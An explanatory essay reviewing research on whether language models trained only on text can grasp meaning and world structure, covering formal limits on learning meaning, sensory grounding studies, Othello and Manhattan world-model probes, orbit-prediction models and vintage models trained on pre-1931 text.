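One reader of the summary, Wolfgang Stegemann, correctly objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that reference does not amount to understanding. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also choose because they guide successful behaviour. This objection is stronger, because if a thermostat can meet both conditions, reference is easy to achieve, and we learn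 little about a model's intelligence by showing that it has reference.

### A secret number

The debate so far rests on thought experiments. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) analyzed part of it mathematically. They started from Bender and Koller's concession that the tests programmers often write into their code, such as a line asserting that a variable equals 3, reveal something about what the code does. Merrill and colleagues asked how much of the code's meaning a learner could work out if it could find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

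A learner can fully recover meaning in some languages, such as those where every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that has the same value as the given expression, then uses that string's position in the list as the expression's meaning. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

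This fails once an expression's value can depend on its context. In a hypothetical family of programming languages, M stands for a secret number, which may be infinite, and a program checks whether a number n is less than M. The learner may ask, for any n, whether the result equals "True". If M is infinite, the answer is always yes. But the learner has to stop asking eventually, and if the largest number it tried was 1,000, M could also be 1,001, so whatever it concludes will be wrong for one of the two languages.

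The proof is correct, but it counts the learner as failing if it is wrong about even one number, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 30 questions for numbers up to a billion. A person who could only ask the same questions would also never be sure whether M was infinite. Merrill and colleagues suspect that natural language is harder still, but they say that they prove nothing about it.

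### What the speaker meant

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) set a limit that researchers can measure in real speech. They ask how often anyone could tell what a speaker meant from the words alone.

In their model, a speaker is in some context C, which covers everything except the current utterance, including who is there, what they can see and what they have already said. The speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses an utterance U to express it. A listener who shares the context uses both U and C to infer the meaning. A text-only listener, as they define it, gets U without C.

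They measure uncertainty in bits, much like the loss of a language model. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance. It has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part, H(M|U,C), is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small, because people usually understand each other. The second part, I(M;C|U), is the uncertainty that knowing the context would remove.

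Mandarin speakers, for example, often leave out a pronoun when it is obvious. After dinner, someone might ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" Suppose the words alone make "you" and "them" equally likely as the subject, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Everyone at the table knows that the speaker means "you", so the first part is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

The limit on accuracy follows from a standard result called Fano's inequality. Suppose there are K possible meanings and a decoder, which can be any method of guessing the meaning from the utterance, is right with probability p. To find out the true meaning, you could first ask whether the guess was right. The answer is worth H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. If the guess was wrong, K − 1 meanings remain, and it takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits to tell which is correct. So the uncertainty can't be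 larger than the two together:

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(K − 1)

If there are four possible meanings and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, no decoder can be right more than about 81% of the time. At 81% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.70 + 0.19 × 1.585, or almost exactly 1 bit. At 90%, it would be only 0.63 bits, which is less than the 1 bit that remains.

A decoder can be right 81% of the time if one meaning has that probability and the other three share the rest equally. Many decoders will do worse. If the one bit of uncertainty comes from two equally likely meanings, as with the chewing gum, even the best decoder is right only half the time.

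If two people use the same words to mean different things, a model that receives only those words has to give both the same answer, because it does the same computation each time. More training can't help it tell the two meanings apart. A person who read only those words on a slip of paper couldn't tell them apart either.

### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

After checking the limit on small artificial languages, Cheng and Cotterell turned to Chinese television subtitles. They used 904,996 short utterances with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of cases. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker intended. They ran the sentences through six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also learned from images. Using a sample of 50,000 sentences, they trained small decoders to predict the pronoun from the models' internal activations.

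No model exceeded the calculated ceiling of about 93%, but none did much better than a simple baseline that took the pronoun from the sentence if there was one and otherwise guessed "I". The baseline was right 85% of the time. It gets every stated pronoun right, so it guessed correctly in only about a quarter of the sentences where the pronoun was missing. A decoder at the ceiling would be right in about two-thirds of those sentences.

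The second test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip to the other, for instance as "Darkish red". Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener had picked the right chip. The models got only the description, and the decoders had to place the colour within 0.2 of the true one, in a space where each of three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1. The ceiling was 0.70, and all six models scored below it. The human listeners didn't need such precision, because they could see the three chips and only had to choose one.

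Both ceilings are estimates, and the true ones may be higher. For the pronouns, Cheng and Cotterell counted 13 possible forms (the 12 pronouns and the gap), which leaves out any clue in the rest of the sentence. For the colours, they estimated the uncertainty from the errors of a trained classifier, because people's descriptions were too varied to count. A better classifier would make fewer errors and so raise the ceiling. They also say that larger models than they had the resources to test might get closer to the ceiling.

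The models that had learned from images did not stand out in the pronoun test. That makes sense, because they got the same bare sentences as the others. None of the models had information about the situation at the moment of guessing, and pictures seen in training can't replace that.

This also shows why the paper's title claims more than its theorems prove. The context C includes the earlier conversation, which a language model normally reads too. If the previous line mentions who has been buying chewing gum, a text-only model can use that information. Someone could also type in the colours of the three chips as numbers. The theorems limit what anyone can get from a single utterance, and Cheng and Cotterell leave open how much written context would help.

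They also do not limit performance on tasks in general. To find a flaw in a program or prove a theorem, a model needs to understand the request, but after that its success depends on the program or the mathematics, not on anyone's unspoken intention.

### What text conveys about the senses

Even if text can supply many relations between concepts, it might convey little about how things look, feel or move. In an early test, Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared a text-trained model's internal representations of colour words with the way people perceive colours. Piantadosi and Hill report that the model had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space, which describes how close together or far apart colours are. Other researchers found that a few examples linking words to real colours were enough to align a text-trained model's representations with the colours themselves.

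*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes research showing that people born blind learn a lot about the appearance of animals from language, and that their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions. They learn colour least well. They have touch, hearing and a body, which a language model lacks, so their case supports only the claim that words can carry a good deal of visual knowledge.

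In a broader study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, such as how pleasant a word's associations are. They agreed less on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by smell, and least on motor features, such as how much people use their hands or feet with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

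That study tested finished chatbots, not base models, so a lack of post-training can't explain the gap. The gap may still overstate what the models are missing, since a model can know how people arrange flowers and yet give strange ratings when asked how much this involves the feet. But the order of the results is what we would expect if people write down their opinions more fully than their movements. Whether the gap keeps language models from controlling robots is a separate question, discussed under the argument from a child's visual input.

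### Would an ungrounded model be harmless?

The octopus story suggests that a model could do serious damage without knowing what its words mean, because readers act on what they take a text to mean, however it was produced. A accepted the octopus's reply about the catapult because she supplied the meaning herself, and she would have done the same with bad advice.

Even *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, which argues that language models can't have the intentions that meaning requires, grants that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from what the models write. If so, a person who wants to do harm can also acquire useful knowledge from it.

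A computer can carry out commands in a model's text without anyone interpreting them. If a model writes a command to delete a folder and its harness runs it, the folder is deleted. Bender and Koller count bank accounts and file systems among the things outside language that words can be about, and a model connected to them can act on them by writing and then observe the results. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt, which the octopus could not do with coconuts.

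Lack of grounding makes some harms harder to cause, especially those that depend on skilled movement or on noticing that something looks or smells wrong. But it can also cause harm. If someone tells an agent to "delete the old ones", the words may not make clear whether they mean the drafts or the backups. An agent that doesn't know the situation may misunderstand and successfully delete the wrong files. It could ask first, but only if it notices that the instruction is ambiguous.

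## Othello and Manhattan: what models infer about a world from sequences

Nobody could check what the octopus had worked out about the islands. Board games make such a check possible. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate the position from the list of moves, so researchers can compare the true board with whatever a model has inferred from the same list. A model that keeps track of the board has a small world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which helps to predict it. (Yann LeCun, whose argument comes later, uses the term for something more demanding.)

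### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times since being placed.

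Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Each token stood for the square where a player had put a disc, and the model learned to predict the next token. It was given no information about the board, the rules or the disc colours, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4.

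On new games, the Othello model's most likely move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network of the same design. Memorized games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

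The researchers used probes to look for a board inside the model. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a much smaller program that learns to predict something from the activations alone, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe succeeds on games it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain that information in some form.

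The simplest probe, a linear one, computes a weighted sum of the activations. It got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong on the trained model, but about 26% wrong on an untrained one.

Such a result leaves two doubts. A complex probe might compute some of the board itself from a record of the moves in the activations, and the model might represent the board without using that representation.

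Li and colleagues addressed the second doubt by editing the model's internal board. They took an unfinished game, picked a square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read a different colour there. Then they let the model finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Othello-GPT made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with the 2.68 expected if the edit had had no effect. On boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The model could not have memorised continuations for those boards, so it must have been using its internal board to find legal moves.

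*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gave a simpler description. The activations record whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so the code for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe trained to detect black and white had missed this, but one trained to detect "mine" and "yours" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. This also removes most of the first doubt, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which can't work out a long series of flips by itself. The researchers could then flip a disc in the model's internal representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with 0.10 errors per position.

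A probe can get some of its accuracy without tracking flips, since many discs never flip. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a baseline that uses who played on each square, and when, but ignores flips. The evidence for a world model held up best with the "mine" and "yours" coding.

Even this model doesn't always work from the complete board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. A shortcut may be enough when few squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the model's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

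### Driving through Manhattan

A model can also predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

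For their main experiment, they represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each taxi ride as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or southwest. One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, a second from shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

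When the models were given a starting point and destination that had not been paired in training, 96% to 99% of the routes they wrote were ones a taxi could drive. The first model found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. Some streets on the map were labelled northwest but led east, and others could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not account for the flaws in the model's map.

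In another test, they gave a model two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead. The taxi has the same options from there whichever route it took, but the random-walk model treated the two routes alike in only half the cases, and the shortest-route model in a tenth.

Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving the destination reachable. The table gives the share of rides in which the model still produced a valid route.

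| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The two models look equally good without detours. But the model trained on shortest routes had no examples of getting back on course, because a taxi on the shortest route never goes off course, whereas random walks lead nearly everywhere. The random-walk model was also about 17 times larger and had far more training data. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on varied shortest routes was as large as the random-walk model and scored less than 5% at a detour rate of 10%.

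The Othello models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues had also trained a version on championship games, and when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. The version trained on random games completed 97%. Expert games resemble shortest routes because good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow. The championship dataset was also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity either.

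### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map of Manhattan inside the random-walk model, although the impossible streets had seemed to show that it had no proper one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the correct turn from the new position, compared with only 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

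The model failed because it lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activations, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can be stronger, and the model produces a turn that is possible only there. This happened mostly late in rides that were still far from their destination. Training rides typically began 9 turns from the destination, but in the test used to draw the map the typical distance was 32. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under a severe form of the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so the repair was partial.

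By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in the models trained on shortest routes. These models did contain something like a compass, which encoded the direction of the destination and influenced their turns. Knowing the direction works well on direct routes but isn't enough to determine which streets exist.

So the famous picture of impossible streets came from a model with a good map, while the models that handled detours worst lacked one. The original tests correctly showed that all of these models were unreliable in unfamiliar situations, but couldn't show why.

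### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with his law of gravity. Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses, such as calculating the force on a planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned anything like that law.

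They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a series of positions. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is the maximum.)

Next, they adapted the model to predict forces. For our own solar system, they trained it on 1% of the true forces and had it predict the rest. With so few examples, the predictions depend heavily on what the model has already learned. If it had been calculating gravity all along, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces well, but its predictions were poor.

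In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

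The test was solvable because Vafa and colleagues had included two true forces from each test system in the training examples. Within a system only the distance changes, so a model that applied Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from those two. It would have needed them because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about that mass.

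*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the way the model received positions. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two random words, and the model never fully learned their order. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

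Liu and colleagues used a simplified set of orbits, replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The result depended on how many past positions the model could use. With 100, a linear probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999), but the shape less well.

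The reason is visible in a standard approximation for motion over a short time Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A model with only two positions needs something like this calculation, but one with 100 can fit an ellipse to them and follow it. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate predictions because it is less sensitive to noise.

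This complicates Yudkowsky's argument that training on prediction pushes a model towards the process behind the data. The better predictor here had learned Kepler's ellipses, which describe these orbits correctly but would be no use for a planet with two suns. To get Newton's version, the researchers had to limit the model in a way they chose because they already knew Newton's law. They also checked the result only with probes, not by adapting the model to a new task.

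### Why the results are compatible

A true model of the source can predict the next token well, and so can a large collection of local rules, such as "after two turns north on this avenue, turn east". Both get the same score as long as the test resembles the training data, but their scores differ when a taxi is forced off its route or when a model of orbits has to predict forces.

A model that tracks the world may still keep only the information it needs for its predictions. Vafa and colleagues adapted an Othello model to reconstruct the board and found that its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. Its original training had never rewarded it for getting discs right when they didn't affect the legal moves. The model had still learned a lot about the board, since after further training it could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared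 with 75.4% for a network that hadn't first learned from games.

Tests in unfamiliar situations are therefore necessary, but a failure can have more than one cause. A model that lost track of its location and a model that never had a map both produced impossible turns, and researchers needed probes and edits to tell the two apart.

### Larger models

The Othello result carries over to larger networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Models trained on ordinary text also form representations of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work showing that a linear probe can read places and dates from Llama-2's activations.

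Larger models have also solved tasks without having a coherent picture of them. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. A year later, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly. Newton's law appears in many texts, but knowing it was not enough to make the models apply it. All of these models are now old, and the orbit test covered only five solar systems.

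Later training seems to help models use such knowledge. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), only models trained to reason before answering navigated well through written descriptions of a grid. Ordinary chat models with 70 to 123 billion parameters explored competently but almost never reached the target. Training on the consequences of actions can help too. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to simulate a household in text stayed accurate when the rooms had a new layout.

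### What follows for claims about risk

Knowing whether a language model has a world model or only statistics doesn't settle what it will do in an unfamiliar setting, although people who think these models are dangerous sometimes argue for the first and sceptics reply with the second. The taxi model trained on shortest routes found the best route between most new pairs of points without a faithful map, while the random-walk model had a good map but still got lost on long rides.

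A company might want to know whether an agent could break into a computer network unlike any it was trained on. Evidence that the agent has an internal map of typical networks would make success more plausible, but it might still lose track of which machine it is on. Evidence that it relies on local rules would not show that the agent is harmless, because most networks resemble others and the rules may be good enough to break in. Testers would have to change passwords, remove tools and block the usual paths, then see whether the agent recovers.

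The same applies to reassuring results. An agent that follows its instructions in 99% of ordinary tests could match either column of the detour table, and tests without detours can't show which. The taxi models also got no feedback when their routes used a street that doesn't exist, whereas an agent that runs a bad command usually gets an error message and can try something else.

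## Models trained on old text, and the attempt to rediscover relativity

Vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, make it easier to test whether a language model can work out something its training text doesn't contain. They can't recite later discoveries, and the experimenter can look up what those discoveries were. A current model asked to derive general relativity can recite the theory, because thousands of books explain it. If the experimenter asks it instead for a theory that nobody has yet, physicists may need years to find out whether the answer is right.

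Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily, he suggested training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive by itself at general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. He thinks current systems fall short of that because their abilities are so uneven.

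Several groups have built vintage models this year. The models are still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*.

### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on web pages, so that any difference between the two models should come from the text.

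To see whether the cutoff was real, they measured talkie's loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could program. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so a vintage model can't have learned to program from its corpus. They put a few short Python programs in the prompt as examples, then gave the model problems from HumanEval, the test that ERNIE could reproduce almost in full. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, but they did solve some, and larger vintage models solved more.

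All the correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or slightly changed copies of an example. In the best of them, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the scoring is too generous to tell. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, and a model that copied the encoder and changed symbols at random would sometimes produce the minus sign. It would help to know how often talkie made that change compared with other one-character changes. Even so, the result shows that a model can do things that nobody in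 its corpus did, since the examples in the prompt were enough for talkie to do a little programming.

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language and arithmetic but worse on general knowledge, partly because some questions were about things that didn't exist in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

The result reverses on the benchmark in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which has 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One scoring method compared the probability a model gave the original answer with the probabilities it gave several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that involved filling gaps in period texts, talkie preferred the right answer 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. But when models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than any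 vintage model.

Levine and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to subject matter and errors in scanned text. Most of the old text came from software that transcribes images of pages, and in a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned "Dorothy" into "Dor(|tliy". In a controlled experiment, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Modern AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

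In April 2026 the team hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer. In June, the project's page of released models, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, listed only 13-billion-parameter versions. Underwood and colleagues were still testing that size in September.

### Leaks from the future

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered the training corpus with a program that searches for phrases from the wrong period, but some later text got through. For example, an old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date.

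In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such leaks. They trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several other vintage models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Under their strict rule, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and said something correct that wasn't already in the question.

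One version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the events up to its cutoff and 0.1% of the later ones, or about one event out of 1,168. The chat version of talkie recalled 34.5% of earlier events and no later ones. Under a looser rule that ignored the year, it recalled 0.9% of later events.

A low score is weak evidence that a corpus is clean, because a model that recalls only 6% of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most of those that leaked. The strict test found no leak in talkie, even though talkie could name the president of 1936.

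Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to publications that appear in many volumes over the years. The library may date such a series by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a work from before 1913. This is a serious problem for the Einstein test, because scientific journals run for decades, and a journal founded in 1850 may explain general relativity in its 1920 volume.

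Later text can also enter during post-training. Researchers who want a base model to answer questions need examples of good answers, and the easiest source is a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues started with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then trained talkie on ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the ratings stage, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in lists, like an article on the web. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting their model's example answers to words from the old passage each was based on, plus a few common function words.

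### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to trying the Einstein test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and wanted it to arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. According to 张, Hla described to it phenomena that were already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

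In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should throw them out faster. In fact brighter light releases more electrons, while their greatest speed depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets:

greatest energy of an electron = h × f − W

Here f is the frequency of the light, which determines its colour; h is a constant of nature; and W is the energy an electron needs to escape the metal. Each electron absorbs one packet with energy h × f. Brighter light contains more packets, but each packet has no more energy.

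One answer from Machina Mirabilis was that the light breaks up into a great number of independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's packets, but the model didn't develop the idea. Explaining why colour matters also requires the link between a packet's energy and its frequency, which the answer lacked. The idea that light comes in separate pieces wasn't new, since Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier.

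The answer may also draw on knowledge from after 1900. Luo and colleagues, who call the model GPT-1900, note that its training in following instructions used answers freely written by modern language models. Those models were trained on text about photons, and their way of describing light could have influenced GPT-1900 even if none of the examples mentioned quantum physics.

Machina Mirabilis failed in most cases. 张 describes it as mostly imitating the phrases of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena are connected. One good sentence among many bad ones is consistent with that description, because a model that recombines such phrases will occasionally produce a sentence that looks prophetic to a reader who knows what came next.

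### Why the failures are weak evidence

Luo and colleagues also gave base models three standard multiple-choice tests. Two have science questions for schoolchildren, and in the third the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
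| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. A model that weak would not be expected to discover quantum mechanics, so we can learn almost nothing from its failure about models that can do research. Even talkie performs only slightly better than GPT-2, despite having about nine times as many parameters.

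The scores somewhat understate what the vintage models can do, because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the everyday scenes in the style of around 1800, GPT-1900 rose from 32.3% to 36.0% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. That still left a gap of 18 points, so the modern wording explains only part of the difference.

Most of the rest probably comes from the amount and quality of text. The small modern model SmolLM3 was trained on about 43 times as many tokens as talkie, and on cleaner text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like GPT-3.5, which ran the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a big improvement but still far weaker than the best current models.

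The language of the text matters too. Talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English, while Einstein published in German and the leading journals in his area of physics were also German. These models therefore mostly could not read work that an English-speaking physicist in 1911 could have read.

Post-training makes a large difference even to what a model can recall. Under the strict rule, talkie answered 2.9% of the questions about earlier events correctly before post-training and 34.5% afterwards. Most of that knowledge must already have been in the base model, which hadn't learned to answer questions. If getting a date from a vintage model takes this much work, a few prompts about physics are a poor test of whether it could contribute to a theory.

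Researchers could also add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, since a program that checks calculations needs no physics from after 1911. This would make the test closer to how developers build current models, but a success would no longer show what text alone can do.

So for now, only a success on the Einstein test would be convincing. If a vintage model rediscovered general relativity, and researchers searched its corpus and post-training data and found no leaks, they would have refuted the claim that models can't get beyond their text. If the model failed, any of the handicaps above could be the cause, and some of them will persist because the supply of old text is limited.

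### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, who works for Hassabis's company, thinks the handicaps are irrelevant. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that current language models couldn't have invented general relativity even with everything Einstein knew, because they lack a kind of reasoning that inventing it required.

He uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose rain makes streets wet. If you know that it rained, you can work out that the street is wet, which is deduction. If you have seen many rainy days and many wet streets, you can infer the rule itself, which is induction. And if you see a wet street and conclude that it probably rained, that is abduction, a guess at an explanation. Zahavy also counts the invention of an entirely new rule as abduction, and this is what he thinks language models can't do. (They make guesses of the wet-street kind all the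 time, for instance when they find the likely cause of an error in a program.)

Induction couldn't have led to general relativity, he argues, because the existing theory's predictions had almost no error left to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its inertia, which is why everything falls at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by assuming an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that looks for the simplest way to improve its predictions would also add a planet rather than change the geometry of space and time.

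Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because it needs premises. Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. It might even find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

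That leaves the assumptions themselves, above all the equivalence principle, which Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. It is the idea that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. If a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space lets go of some objects, they all seem to her to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of, because the floor is accelerating toward them. From inside the elevator, she cannot tell that she isn't standing on a planet. Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at the principle by imagining the physical sensations, which a model of text cannot do. As a remedy, he proposes a simulated environment in which an AI system can act and see what happens. This is a world model in a stronger sense than the board inside Othello-GPT.

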